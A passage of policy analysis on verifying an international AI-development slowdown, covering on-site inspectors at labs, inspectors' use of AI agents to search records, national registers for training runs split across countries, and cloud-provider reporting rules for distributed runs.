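AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes closer access, in which inspectors work alongside employees at AI labs and data centers, question them and examine the hardware. It also suggests that inspectors could use AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search company records for possible violations. Outside agents seem safer if the inspectors suspect the company of cheating. Inspectors at the developer could learn which sites its engineers use,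 and inspectors at the cloud companies could check whether that list is complete.

If a future training run on Microsoft's AI WAN used chips in Wisconsin and at the planned site in Narvik, Norway, neither the American nor the Norwegian total would show the run's full size. Under the draft agreement, every country's register would go to a joint technical body, which would pass all of its information to the United States and China. But this works only if each host country joins. The coalition would stop selling AI chips to countries that stayed out, though they might still have chips they had already bought.

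A violation across borders could also be hard to blame on anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their chips or territory, because they may be able to spot one sooner than an international verifier. The verifier could treat silence as a sign of complicity. That works poorly when a run is split evenly across four providers' sites and each provider sees only a quarter that looks legal. A better rule might require providers to report any job that regularly exchanges model updates with another site, whatever its size. The verifier could then combine the reports from the four sites, even if no provider had seen anything wrong.
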